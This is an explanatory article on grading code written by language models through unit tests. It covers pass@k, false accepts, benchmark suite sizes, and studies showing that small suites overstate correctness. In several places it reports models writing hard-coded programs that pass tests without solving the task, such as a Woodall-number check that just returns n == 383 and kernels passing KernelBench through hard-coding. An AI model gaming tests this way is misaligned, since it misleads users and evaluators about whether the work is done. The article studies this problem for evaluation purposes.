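# Grading LLM-generated functions: one test case or a suite of many inputs

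## What does it mean to grade a generated function by running it?

A large language model can write a computer program from a description in ordinary language. Researchers usually check whether the program does what the description asks by running it on several inputs and comparing its outputs with those a correct program would give. They call this property functional correctness. Software developers have long checked their own code in the same way, using short automatic checks called unit tests, and since about 2021 this has been the standard way to compare language models that write code. In a typical task, the model writes one self-contained function of a few lines, which is a named piece of code that takes in values and returns a value.

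### One function and its test suite

A convenient example comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper in which OpenAI introduced its code-writing model Codex along with HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 such tasks. The function receives a non-empty list of integers and has to return the sum of the odd elements that stand in even positions. One correct solution in the programming language Python is:

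```python
def solution(lst):
    return sum(x for x in lst[::2] if x % 2 == 1)
```

The expression `lst[::2]` takes every second element, beginning with the first, and the condition after `if` keeps the odd ones.

The *input domain* is the set of all inputs that the task requires the function to handle correctly, here every non-empty list of integers. "Non-empty" is a *precondition*, a stated condition that an input must meet to belong to the domain. The function's behavior on an empty list therefore doesn't affect whether it is correct.

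A *test case* is one input together with the output that a correct function must give for it, such as the list [5, 8, 7, 1] and the number 12. This test case also settles whether positions are counted from zero or one, which the wording leaves open. Counting from zero, as programmers do, puts 5 and 7 in even positions and makes the answer 12, whereas counting from one would make it 1.

A *test suite* is the set of test cases on which the function is graded. The task description contains two more examples, which form a small suite with the first. The *oracle* is what decides whether an output is right. In this suite it is a stored number. It can also be a *reference solution*, an implementation that the graders assume is correct and run on the same inputs, or a check on some property of the output. For example, a sorted list must be in order and contain the same elements as before.

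The table shows how three candidate functions perform on the suite. Candidate A is the correct solution above. Candidate B doesn't check for oddness. Candidate C does, but reads only positions 0, 2 and 4. The last row is an input from outside the suite.

| Input | Expected | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [5, 8, 7, 1] | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| [30, 13, 24, 321] | 0 | 0 | 54 | 0 |
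| [2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 7] (extra) | 7 | 7 | 13 | 0 |

The third test case exposes B. Nothing in the suite exposes C.

### Why researchers run code instead of comparing texts

Generated programs may be faulty or even harmful, so Chen and colleagues ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps a program away from the host machine and the network. An older and easier method was to score generated code by how much its text resembled a reference solution. The usual score was BLEU, which comes from machine translation and measures how many short runs of words two texts share.

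How alike two functions look is an unreliable guide to whether they behave the same way. The Codex answer that Chen and colleagues print for the odd-elements task loops over the positions and tests each one for evenness, while the version above takes a slice of the list, yet both return the same number for every list in the domain. Changing `== 1` to `== 0` in the version above leaves the text almost identical, but the function then adds up the even elements. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) gives a smaller example, in which `if (b)` and `if (b == true)` do the same thing when b is a true-or-false value, but a text match counts the difference as an error.

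Measurements agree with the examples. When Chen and colleagues plotted BLEU scores for right and wrong Codex programs on four random tasks, the two distributions overlapped heavily. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) tested models on APPS, a benchmark of 10,000 problems from programming websites, and found that BLEU ranked models in the wrong order. On interview-level problems, GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters, solved 0.57% and the much smaller GPT-2 solved 0.33%, yet GPT-2 had the higher BLEU score, 29.7 against 29.1. Both models' BLEU scores also rose as the problems got harder, even though the models solved fewer of them.

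More elaborate likeness scores do not solve the problem. In *Out of the BLEU*, Evtikhiev, Sokolov and colleagues (2022) compared six of them with ratings by software developers, who judged how helpful each piece of generated code was on a scale from 0 to 4. When two models' scores on Python one-liners differed by less than 5 points out of 100, none of the six reliably identified the model the developers rated higher. The researchers still expected such scores to remain in use, because tests need a carefully built dataset for every new setting. That objection to tests matters somewhat for code that is hard to run on its own, but little for short functions. Likeness scores now have a supporting role at most. For example, *CodeForge-MA*, a 2026 paper on training models to write code, uses one as a smooth signal of training stability and never to choose between models.

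### What a pass establishes

A pass means that the function gave no wrong output on the tested inputs. It doesn't show whether the function is right on the rest of the domain, which is infinite in the example. One wrong output, however, proves the function wrong no matter how many other cases it passes, provided that the input is in the domain and the oracle is right. Passes can prove a function correct only when the domain is small enough to test every input, such as the four possible inputs to a function of two true-or-false values.

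How wrong a wrong function is depends on the inputs it will meet. The *failure rate* is the probability that the function gives a wrong output on an input drawn from a stated distribution:

θ = P(f(x) is wrong), with x drawn from the distribution D.

A failure rate depends on both the candidate and the distribution of inputs, so it is undefined until the distribution is stated. Candidate C has a failure rate of zero on lists of up to six elements, because they have no even positions beyond 0, 2 and 4. On lists of ten positive integers, each equally likely to be odd or even, C fails whenever position 6 or position 8 holds an odd number, which happens with probability 1 − (1/2)² = 0.75.

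A suite can misjudge a function in two ways. One is a *false accept*, when the suite passes a wrong function, as the three-case suite passes C. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example from HumanEval. The task was to return the common elements of two lists, without repeats and in sorted order. ChatGPT's function sorted the elements, but its last step converted them to a set, a Python type that does not preserve order. The function still passed all of the benchmark's original tests.

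A *false reject* is a correct function that the suite fails. If the odd-elements description had come without its examples, a programmer could reasonably have counted positions from one and would then have failed the first test case. Time limits can have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues stopped programs after 3 seconds per test on the APPS problems. With 1,000 attempts per problem, Codex solved 25.0% of the introductory ones, or 27.8% if we count programs that timed out on some test but gave no wrong answer. Whether those programs are false rejects depends on whether speed was part of the task.

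### All the tests, or a share of them?

Under the usual rule, a function passes a suite only if it passes every test case, so a function that passes 9 of 10 tests scores 0. Scoring it by the share of tests passed would give 0.9. Hendrycks and colleagues reported both measures, calling the first "strict accuracy" and the second "test case average". On introductory problems, GPT-Neo passed 14.7% of the test cases but passed every test case on only 3.9% of the problems.

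They reported the share because models in 2021 solved so few problems that the strict score could hide real improvement. They expected later research to drop the share once models became capable enough. Chen and colleagues dropped it the same year, and today's benchmarks mostly leave it out too. *CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 185 Python tasks, gives each task a binary grade. To pass, a solution must pass every *hidden test*, which is a grading test withheld from the model while it writes or repairs the code.

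There are good reasons for the strict rule. If one model writes ten functions that each fail one of their ten tests, and another writes nine that pass every test and one that fails them all, both average 90% of the tests, but the first model has not written a single function that passes its suite. Grading by the share of tests passed also gives credit to trivial functions. One that always returns 0 passes one of the three odd-elements tests. A share of 0.9 also doesn't mean a failure rate of 0.1 unless someone drew the ten inputs at random from the distribution of interest, and people who write tests usually choose inputs deliberately.

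Under the strict rule, a single faulty test case fails every correct function, whereas share-scoring would take only a tenth of a point from each. The strict rule therefore depends heavily on the tests being right.

### Several attempts at one task: pass@k

A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a different program each time. Kulal and colleagues, whose system searched through many candidate programs, counted a task as solved if the system produced an acceptable program within a fixed number of trials. Chen and colleagues made a version of this, called *pass@k*, the standard measure. It is the estimated probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes the test suite.

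One could draw exactly k programs per task and see whether any passes, but the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n of programs (200 in their experiments), counted the number c that passed, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs picked at random from the n contain none that passes: C(n, k) counts all possible picks and C(n−c, k) counts the picks made up entirely of failures. Subtracting from 1 leaves the chance that at least one passes. The benchmark score is the average over tasks.

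Say a model writes n = 10 programs for a task and c = 3 of them pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.3. For k = 2, 21 of the 45 possible pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. For k = 5, the same calculation gives 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Chen and colleagues show that a simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, is biased. It treats the draws as if the same program could be picked twice, and its estimates are too low on average. For k = 5 it gives only 0.83.

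The letter c counts programs that pass the suite, some of which may be incorrect. Papers tend to blur this distinction. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) and *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* (2026) both define c as the number of "correct samples". If one of the three passing programs above is a false accept, only two are correct, and the chance of a correct program in two draws falls from 0.53 to 0.38. If all three are false accepts, the chance is zero, but pass@5 is still 0.92. The formula gives an unbiased estimate of passing, but it doesn't correct for the suite's false accepts.

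Pass@k for large k is also a generous measure, since someone who wants to use the code has to know which of the k programs is correct. Even strong models solve some tasks in only some of their attempts. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.4 on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with much larger test suites. The model solved 96.95% of the tasks in at least one of five attempts and 88.41% in all five.

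### How MBPP and HumanEval set the custom

Two benchmarks from 2021 established most of these practices, including the use of small test suites. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena et al., 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems). Crowdworkers at Google wrote its 974 tasks, each with a short description, a solution and three test cases. The median solution is five lines long. The test cases are Python assertions, which stop the program with an error if a condition is false. For a function that checks whether a number is one less than twice its reverse, the three assertions require "false" for 70 and 23 and "true" for 73, so a function that always returns "false" would pass two of them.

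Austin and colleagues included all three of MBPP's assertions in the prompt, then graded the model's answer on the same three. With three assertions in the prompt, the model solved only three more problems than with one. Their largest model solved 59.6% of the test problems, counting a problem as solved if any of 80 programs passed. *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* still includes the assertions in the prompt.

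HumanEval's grading tests are not part of the request, though many of its descriptions contain worked examples. Chen and colleagues wrote the 164 tasks by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of the public code on GitHub, where many existing problems already had solutions. They reported an average of 7.7 tests per task. Liu and colleagues later counted an average of 9.6, with a median of 7, a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 105. Four tasks raise the average because their suites compare the function with a reference solution on 100 or more random inputs. Without those comparisons, the average is 7.3 and the maximum is 26.

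These small suites tested weak models. In 2021, Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval at the first attempt, and GPT-3 solved none of it. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) find in *Vibe Coding*, a review of AI-assisted programming, that the early benchmarks are saturated, meaning that strong models now score too close to the maximum to be distinguished, although larger suites lower the scores. Typical suite size has changed much less than the models have. CodeAssay, from August 2026, averages 9.2 tests per task, and only about half of them count towards the grade.

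## What does a pass on one input show?

A pass on one input rules out only the functions that return a wrong output for that input. For example, a function that returns 4 for the input 2 may square the input, double it, add 2 to it, or always return 4. Testing the input 3 would separate these four functions, which return 9, 6, 5 and 4, but infinitely many other functions agree with the squaring function on both 2 and 3.

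Early testing research looked for finite sets of inputs on which a pass would imply correctness on all others. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) explain why this fails for all but trivial classes of programs. If a method could produce such a set for any program, one could decide whether two programs are equivalent by running both on that set, but no algorithm can decide this for ordinary programming languages. They settled for the weaker conclusion that a passing program is either correct or "pathological", meaning that it did not come from a competent programmer who understood the task. What a pass shows therefore depends partly on who or what wrote the program.

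### Two wrong programs that passed

Language models do sometimes write pathological programs. Austin and colleagues print one from their work on MBPP. The task is to check whether a number is a Woodall number, which is a number of the form n·2ⁿ − 1. The sequence begins 1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383, 895. The three assertions, all of which the model saw in its prompt, require "true" for 383 and "false" for 254 and 200. Shortened, the model's program is

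```python
def is_woodall(n):
    return n == 383
```

The program passes all three assertions but is wrong on every Woodall number except 383. Its failure rate is still low for most input distributions. It gives a wrong answer on only six of the integers from 1 to 1,000, so a test on one chosen uniformly at random has a 0.6% chance of revealing the error. A tester would need about 167 such random tests on average to find the error, but could find it in one test by choosing the input 7.

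In the second case, the model copied nothing. The task was to remove the first and last occurrence of a given character from a string. All the solutions that Austin and colleagues sampled from their best model passed the three assertions, but they all deleted every occurrence of the character.

| String and character | Required output | Output if every occurrence goes |
|---|---|---|
| hello, l | heo | heo |
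| abcda, a | bcd | bcd |
| PHP, P | H | H |
| hellolloll, l (added later) | helollol | heoo |

In each of the three original test strings, the character occurs exactly twice, so a function that wrongly acts on every occurrence gives the same result as one that acts on only the first and last. All three tests miss this fault, and a hundred more strings of the same kind would miss it too. A single string with three occurrences would expose it.

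Researchers in automated program repair knew of this problem before language models came to dominate the field. *Automatic Programming* (Lyu, Ray and colleagues, 2024), a survey, describes it as "test-data overfitting", meaning that the repaired program passes the given tests but fails others.

To find out how common such cases were, Austin and colleagues picked 50 of their 500 test problems and wrote adversarial test cases for them, intended to break solutions that only looked right. The model had solved 33 of the 50 problems under the normal tests, but only 29 under both sets of tests. By this estimate, about 12% of the solutions that passed the normal tests were wrong. The researchers called that a nontrivial fraction but noted that almost 90% of the solutions did generalize. They considered hard-coding of the Woodall kind very rare, partly because the model did almost as well when its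 prompt contained one assertion instead of three.

The 12% is a rough figure because it rests on four problems out of 33, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 28%. It may also be too low as an estimate for individual programs, because a problem still counted as solved even if only one of its 80 programs passed the new tests. The adversarial tests could also have missed faults.

### How much should one pass change a grader's estimate?

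Graders usually have some idea how often a model gets tasks of a given kind right, and they can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how much a pass should raise that estimate.

Suppose a model writes correct programs 60% of the time. Half of its wrong programs fail on 90% of inputs, and the other half fail on only 5%. The grader runs each program once, on an input drawn at random from the distribution that defines these failure rates. Out of 1,000 programs, we should expect the following:

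| Kind of program | Before the test | Pass the test | Share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 600 | 74% |
| Fails on 90% of inputs | 200 | 20 | 2.5% |
| Fails on 5% of inputs | 200 | 190 | 23.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 810 | 100% |

Of the programs, 81% pass the test, and 74% of those (600/810) are correct. The test catches 180 of the 200 badly wrong programs but only 10 of the 200 subtly wrong ones, so 190 of the 210 wrong programs that pass are subtly wrong.

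In general, if p is the share of correct programs beforehand and q is the probability that a wrong program passes, then

P(correct | pass) = p / (p + (1 − p)q).

In the example, q is the average of 0.1 and 0.95, which is 0.525. The test would be useless if q were 1, because every wrong program would pass, while a pass would prove the program correct if q were 0. The starting share p matters just as much. With the same q of 0.525, a pass raises the chance that a weak model's program is correct from 10% to only 17%, and the chance for a strong model's program from 90% to 94%.

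One pass is better evidence that a program works on typical inputs than that it is correct on every input. Before the test, a program drawn from the 1,000 gives a wrong output on a random input 19% of the time. Among programs that pass, the rate falls to 3.4%, but there is still a 26% chance that one of them, picked at random, is wrong on some input.

### Why is one test worth more than another?

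The probability q varies widely from test to test, partly because outputs take different forms. When the answer is yes or no, a program that flips a coin passes half the time. In the Woodall task, where the answer is "no" for almost all inputs, a program that always answers "no" passes nearly every random test. Sorting ten different numbers is much harder to get right by accident, because only one of the 3,628,800 possible orders is correct.

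But real programs don't shuffle at random, and a long output can be less informative than it looks. For example, GPU kernels, which are short programs that do array arithmetic on graphics processors, may output millions of numbers. *KernelBench* (2025), a widely used benchmark for kernels written by language models, grades them by differential testing. It runs the kernel and a reference implementation on the same random inputs and compares the outputs, allowing for small rounding differences.

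*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) describes an AI-written kernel that passed this check despite a serious bug. The kernel is supposed to add up a column of numbers and apply GELU, a function that is nearly zero for strongly negative values. One of its loops stops a step too early, so it adds only half the column. On the benchmark's usual inputs, the half sum and the full sum are both so negative that GELU turns each into nearly zero. The benchmark tolerates differences of 0.01, and the error would become visible if the half sum rose above about −2.7. In a simulation covering 400,000 output positions, the half sum never rose above −3.7, and the kernel's output never differed from the correct one by more than 0.0005. The outputs all matched for the same reason, so together they gave little more evidence that the kernel was correct than a single output would.

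A lenient check can also make a long output uninformative. *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined a task in the same benchmark that applies softmax to 393,216 elements. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The average share in this task is about 0.0000025, so a kernel that returns only zeros stays well within the tolerance of 0.01 and passes.

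The choice of input matters at least as much as the form of the output. Many kernels include a step called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. KernelBench usually draws its inputs from between 0 and 1. If a kernel applies ReLU directly to those inputs, deleting the step doesn't change the output. A single negative input would reveal that the step is missing, but more draws from the same range would not.

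Du and colleagues measured how many faults one well-chosen input can detect. They planted small faults in correct kernels for 188 problems and kept the 7,384 that at least one of their valid inputs exposed. The benchmark's own five random inputs per problem detected 83.1% of these faults, and one chosen input per problem detected 87.1%. This comparison is biased towards the chosen inputs, because Du and colleagues selected them using the same faults. On faults they had held back from the selection, one chosen input detected 84.5% and five random inputs detected 82.9%, so the chosen input did slightly better with a fifth of the runs.

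Suppose the grader in the 1,000-program example chooses a better input, on which 60% of the subtly wrong programs fail instead of 5%, while the badly wrong ones fail as often as before. Then 80 subtly wrong programs pass instead of 190, and the probability that a passing program is correct is 600/700, or 86%.

Many test inputs don't distinguish between candidate programs. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) reports that between 59% and 76% of the test inputs written by language models, depending on the model, distinguished at least two of the programs sampled for a task. The benchmarks' own tests did about as well. On the remaining inputs, all the sampled programs behaved alike, so a test could only reject all of them or none. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports that for 17 problems in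 CoderEval, a benchmark of Java and Python functions, even a dummy function passed the whole test suite.

A pass also shows less if the model has seen the test case. An example in the prompt still catches programs that crash or do the wrong task. But a wrong program can pass it by repeating the answer, as the Woodall program does, and for such programs q is 1. Models more recent than those of 2021 also produce such programs. Du and colleagues cite 2026 work by Zhang and colleagues, who found generated kernels that passed KernelBench's check through hard-coding.

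Fresh inputs remove that advantage. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that speed up numerical code, uses two secret seeds, the starting values from which a program generates random numbers. An agent can test its code with a scoring tool that draws inputs from one seed, but the final grade uses inputs from the other, so code that fits only the practice inputs fails. The second seed doesn't help when both sets of inputs miss the same bug. For example, if every input were positive, neither set would reveal a missing ReLU.

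### The case for few tests

Most wrong programs are easier to catch than these. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, found that about 16% of 73,785 faulty generated programs failed more than 99% of the tests, and the median program failed about a third.

*KernelBench* supports its choice of five random inputs with an experiment that ran 100 generated kernels on 5 inputs and on 100. Fifty kernels passed every time. Of the others, 17 did not compile, 10 crashed, 4 returned an array of the wrong shape and 19 returned wrong values. Those 19 failed on every input in both runs, so in this experiment one random input would have given the same pass or fail results as 100. *MultiKernelBench* (2025) repeated the comparison on two more hardware platforms and also found that five tests were generally enough.

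*Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) argues more generally that random tests soon find most real defects, including off-by-one errors and mishandled edge cases, because these defects affect a sizable part of the input space. If two programs differ on a share δ of the inputs, one random input misses the difference with probability 1 − δ. The argument is plausible for many off-by-one errors, but edge cases are an odd example, since an empty list or a zero may make up a tiny share of the inputs a random generator produces.

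A more serious weakness of the kernel experiments is that they compare five random inputs with a hundred from the same source. They show that more inputs of that kind add little, but they can't show that the fifty kernels that passed were correct. Biberstein and colleagues checked 6,988 AI-written kernels that had passed KernelBench's random tests, using a method that covers all possible input values at once, and found that 600 (8.6%) were wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points to tasks in the same benchmark where the correct output barely depends on the inputs. One task subtracts 2 from each number and then applies ReLU. The answer is zero for every input between 0 and 1, so a kernel that always returns zeros passes whether it is tested on five such inputs or a hundred.

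One or two inputs are therefore enough to catch most programs with gross faults, such as crashing, misreading the task or getting the main calculation wrong. The faults they miss are mostly subtle, as in the 1,000-program example, and subtle faults are likely to make up a larger share of a better model's mistakes.

### When one random input is close to a proof

For some programs, a single test shows far more than this because their structure is known in advance. Budd and colleagues proved this for a small part of the programming language LISP, in which programs have no conditions or loops and can only take pairs apart and put the pieces together in new pairs. If two such programs do no needless work and give the same output on one input whose basic elements are all different, they agree on every input for which both are defined.

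This is because the output shows where each piece came from. Given the input ((p, q), r), a program that returns (r, p) must have taken the last element and the first, since r and p occur nowhere else. The input ((1, 1), 1) would not show this, because several different programs could return (1, 1). So even here, the single input has to be one that tells such programs apart.

A related result covers arithmetic. A polynomial is an expression built from variables and constants by addition, subtraction and multiplication, and its degree is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any one term, so that 3a²b has degree 3. Two different polynomials can agree at some points, but only at relatively few. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma makes this precise. In the form given in *Simple generators of rational function fields* (2026), it concerns a polynomial f of degree d that is not identically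 zero. If we choose the value of each variable independently and uniformly from a finite set S containing |S| numbers, then

P(f = 0 at the chosen point) ≤ d / |S|.

With one variable, the bound holds because a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, so at most d of the |S| equally likely values can make it zero. With several variables, if xⁱ is the highest power of one variable x in f, then the coefficient of xⁱ is a polynomial in the other variables with degree at most d − i. By the bound for one fewer variable, this coefficient is zero with probability at most (d − i)/|S|. If it is not zero, f becomes a polynomial of degree i in x, which has at most i roots and so is zero with probability at most i/|S|. The two probabilities add up to at most d/|S|.

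To use the lemma for testing, let f be the difference between the candidate's output and the correct one. Suppose the task is to compute (a + b)³ and the candidate returns a³ + 3a²b + 2ab² + b³, with a 2 where there should be a 3. The difference is ab², which has degree 3. If we draw a and b at random from the million integers between 0 and 999,999, then by the lemma the candidate passes one test with probability at most 3/1,000,000. The actual probability is about 2 in a million, since the difference is zero only when a or b is 0. A person choosing a simple test by hand might well pick a = 2 and b = 0, for which the candidate and the correct function both return 8.

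With q at most 0.000003, if 60% of the candidates are correct before testing, the chance that a passing one is wrong is at most about 2 in a million, compared with 26% in the 1,000-program example.

The lemma has its roots in program testing. Lipton (2009) recounts in *The Curious History of the Schwartz-Zippel Lemma* that he and Richard DeMillo published an early version for software engineers in 1978, with a slightly weaker bound. Their main point was that random testing needs fewer points. Without randomness, a tester who can only evaluate the polynomial may need as many as (d + 1)ⁿ points for degree d and n variables, or 1,048,576 points for degree 3 and ten variables.

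Generated code rarely carries the guarantee that the lemma needs. The grader has to know that the difference between the candidate and the correct function is a polynomial of low degree, and one extra line can destroy that:

```python
def cube_of_sum(a, b):
    if a == 12345:
        return 0
    return (a + b) ** 3
```

This function passes a random test from the same million integers with probability 0.999999. A polynomial that matched its error on those integers would need a degree of at least 999,999, and at that degree the lemma gives almost no guarantee. A grader could read the code to check for such a branch, but then much of the evidence comes from the reading rather than the test.

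Most programming tasks also don't involve polynomials. Austin and colleagues labeled a random sample of 100 MBPP tasks and found that 43% involved lists and 19% involved strings. Even the mathematical tasks often need comparisons, rounding or a loop whose length depends on the input.

*Mirage* (2024) describes a system that searches for faster versions of neural-network computations. It states that for general programs, "random tests can hardly provide any correctness guarantees". Mirage's own guarantee covers only candidates built from linear operations, division and at most one exponentiation on any path from input to output. Mirage can rely on that structure because it assembles the candidates itself from a fixed list of operations. It also runs them in exact arithmetic modulo prime numbers, which removes rounding errors. Even so, the guarantee for one test is weak, because a wrong candidate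 may pass with a probability of up to roughly 1 − 1/k, where k is the number of terms in the expression that the test compares with zero. Mirage therefore repeats the test to reduce the risk.

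## By how much have small test sets overstated correctness?

Published estimates of the share of passing programs that are wrong range from about 2% to more than 60%, partly because benchmarks and models differ and partly because studies count different things. In the 1,000-program example above, the measured score was 21 points too high (81% instead of 60%), 26% of the passing programs were wrong, and the test let through 52.5% of the wrong programs. Studies report all three kinds of figure, often under the same name, "false positive rate".

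### Reading the passing solutions

The most direct check is to read programs that passed and see whether they are correct. Li, Choi and colleagues at DeepMind did this in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes a system that writes solutions to programming-contest problems. They picked 50 problems per dataset that a small version of their model had solved, and examined one passing solution for each.

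| Dataset | Tests per problem | Passing solutions that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not applicable |
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| CodeContests, raw | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

CodeContests is the team's own dataset, and its two rows show results before and after the team strengthened the tests. Many of its problems come from Codeforces, a contest site that truncates tests longer than about 400 characters when displaying them, so the raw data lacked many of the large inputs. The team generated new inputs by altering existing ones. They also dropped problems that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose tests all had the same answer. Together, these two steps produced the fall from 62% to 4%.

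Each row is based on 50 solutions, so the estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval is about 18% to 45% for HumanEval and about 0.5% to 14% for the final version of CodeContests.

These rates also depend heavily on how the team obtained the solutions. Their model had only about a billion parameters, and it wrote 200 programs per task for HumanEval, 10,000 for APPS and a million for CodeContests. A million attempts by a weak model are likely to include a wrong program that happens to pass, even if such programs are very rare. We can therefore infer little from the 30% for HumanEval about a strong model's first attempt. The 4% for CodeContests is more impressive than it looks, because its final test suites were used to check the most attempts.

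APPS had almost three times as many tests per problem as HumanEval, yet twice the share of wrong solutions among those that passed. The number of tests alone is therefore a poor guide to how far we can trust a pass. The two rows don't show that extra tests are useless, because APPS problems are harder and the model had more attempts at them.

The last column shows that speed is also a problem. In the final version of CodeContests, 2 of the 50 solutions gave wrong answers, and another 21 were correct but too slow for the contest's limits. Adding more tests of ordinary size would not catch these slow solutions.

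### HumanEval with 80 times as many tests

The best-known measurement came a year later, when Liu and colleagues built HumanEval+ using a method they called EvalPlus. ChatGPT generated new test inputs and a program then varied them, raising the average number of tests per HumanEval task from 9.6 to 764.1. Liu and colleagues then graded code from 26 models on both HumanEval and HumanEval+.

The table shows six of the models. Each wrote one program per task by greedy decoding, always choosing the most likely next piece of text. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

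| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Relative drop | Share of wrong programs that HumanEval had passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 13.8% | 51% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 13.3% | 27% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% | 11.7% | 24% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% | 6.0% | 13% |
| CodeGen-16B | 32.9% | 26.8% | 18.5% | 8% |
| InCoder-6.7B | 15.9% | 12.2% | 23.1% | 4% |

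Liu and colleagues give these drops as percentages of the original score. GPT-4 went from 145 solved tasks to 125, a loss of 12.2 percentage points, or 13.8% of the tasks it had seemed to solve. (Their text gives 13.1% for GPT-4 and 12.6% for ChatGPT, slightly less than the drops calculated from their own scores.) The difference between relative drops and percentage points matters most for weak models. InCoder's 23.1% drop is the largest under greedy decoding, but it amounts to six tasks, or 3.7 points.

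The relative drop is still useful because, with one program per task, it estimates the share of passing programs that were wrong. For GPT-4, this was about one in seven.

The last column shows how many of each model's wrong programs had passed the smaller HumanEval suite, counting a program as wrong if it failed HumanEval+. GPT-4 wrote 39 wrong programs, and 20 of them had passed HumanEval. CodeGen wrote 120, and only 10 had passed. So HumanEval caught nearly all of CodeGen's mistakes but only about half of GPT-4's. This fits the earlier suggestion that subtle faults make up a larger share of a better model's mistakes. It also means a suite can be adequate for one generation of models and too weak for the next.

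Liu and colleagues also randomly sampled 200 programs per task from most of the models and computed pass@k. The largest relative drops were 19.3% for k = 1, 24.9% for k = 10 and 28.9% for k = 100. For ChatGPT, however, the drop shrank from 9.9% at k = 1 to 3.1% at k = 100. A wrong program that passes the small test set doesn't inflate pass@100 if one of the other 99 programs is correct, which is usually the case for a strong model but may not be for a weak one.

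#### Did the larger suite change the ranking?

The two open models in the table, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, both scored higher than ChatGPT on HumanEval+, but neither did on the original HumanEval. Liu and colleagues present this as evidence that weak tests can rank models wrongly.

The evidence for this reversal is weak. On HumanEval+, WizardCoder leads ChatGPT by two tasks out of 164, and Phind leads it by six. The reversal also appears only under greedy decoding. With random sampling, Phind was ahead of ChatGPT on both HumanEval (71.6% against 69.4%) and HumanEval+ (67.0% against 62.5%), and WizardCoder was behind on both. Still, a stricter suite can change the ranking of models with close scores, because one model may lose 6% of its passes and another 13%.

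#### HumanEval and HumanEval+ today

*SEAL* (2026) lists plain HumanEval scores of roughly 96% to 100% for recent models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 100%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* reports 92.56% for the same model on HumanEval+, with a 95% confidence interval of 88.78% to 95.98%. That suggests a gap of about 7 points, compared with 12 for GPT-4 in 2023. The two experiments used different settings, so the 7-point gap is only a rough estimate.

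A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that models now make fewer subtle mistakes in general. HumanEval+ uses the same tasks as HumanEval, which have been public since 2021, and a model that has memorized a correct solution will pass whether there are ten tests or a thousand. Kadam (2026) reviews 628 studies in *Beyond Passing Tests* and describes HumanEval+ as likely contaminated in this way and close to its ceiling for the strongest models. Measuring how much small suites overstate current models' scores requires newer problems.

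### Newer contest problems and stricter judges

LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of problems from recent programming contests, grades solutions with its own tests because many contest sites keep theirs private. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a practice site with private test suites. LeetCode's judge found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones.

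These are large figures for a benchmark built after the problems with HumanEval were well known. Ma and colleagues mention them in their introduction to motivate their own method, but don't say how many solutions there were or which models wrote them. Sites like LeetCode also enforce time limits, so some of the rejected solutions may have been too slow rather than wrong, as many were in CodeContests.

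The rise from medium to hard is expected. Models solve fewer hard problems, so more of the candidate programs are wrong. Even if the tests miss the same fraction of wrong programs, a larger share of the programs that pass will be wrong. Faults in programs for hard problems are probably also more difficult to trigger.

Ma and colleagues describe a second comparison in more detail. On 101 problems from AtCoder, another contest site, they replaced LiveCodeBench's tests with stronger ones, which a language model had generated after analyzing people's correct and incorrect submissions. The tested models' average pass@1 fell by 9.56%, again in relative terms, and Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B swapped places in the ranking. This drop is much smaller than 20% or 40%, but the problems and possibly the models were different, and the new tests were imperfect too. The researchers had a collection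 of wrong programs written by people for each problem, and with 40 tests per problem, the new suites caught all of them on only about 30% of the problems.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a much lower estimate. It examined 216 model-written repairs to LiveCodeBench programs that passed the tests but differed from the known fix, and only 4 of them (1.85%) were wrong. A model repairing a program starts from code that is already mostly right, so it has fewer opportunities to introduce a new fault. All these estimates use LiveCodeBench's tests, yet they range from 2% to 40%, so the benchmark's false-accept rate depends on the kind of program and the problems being tested.

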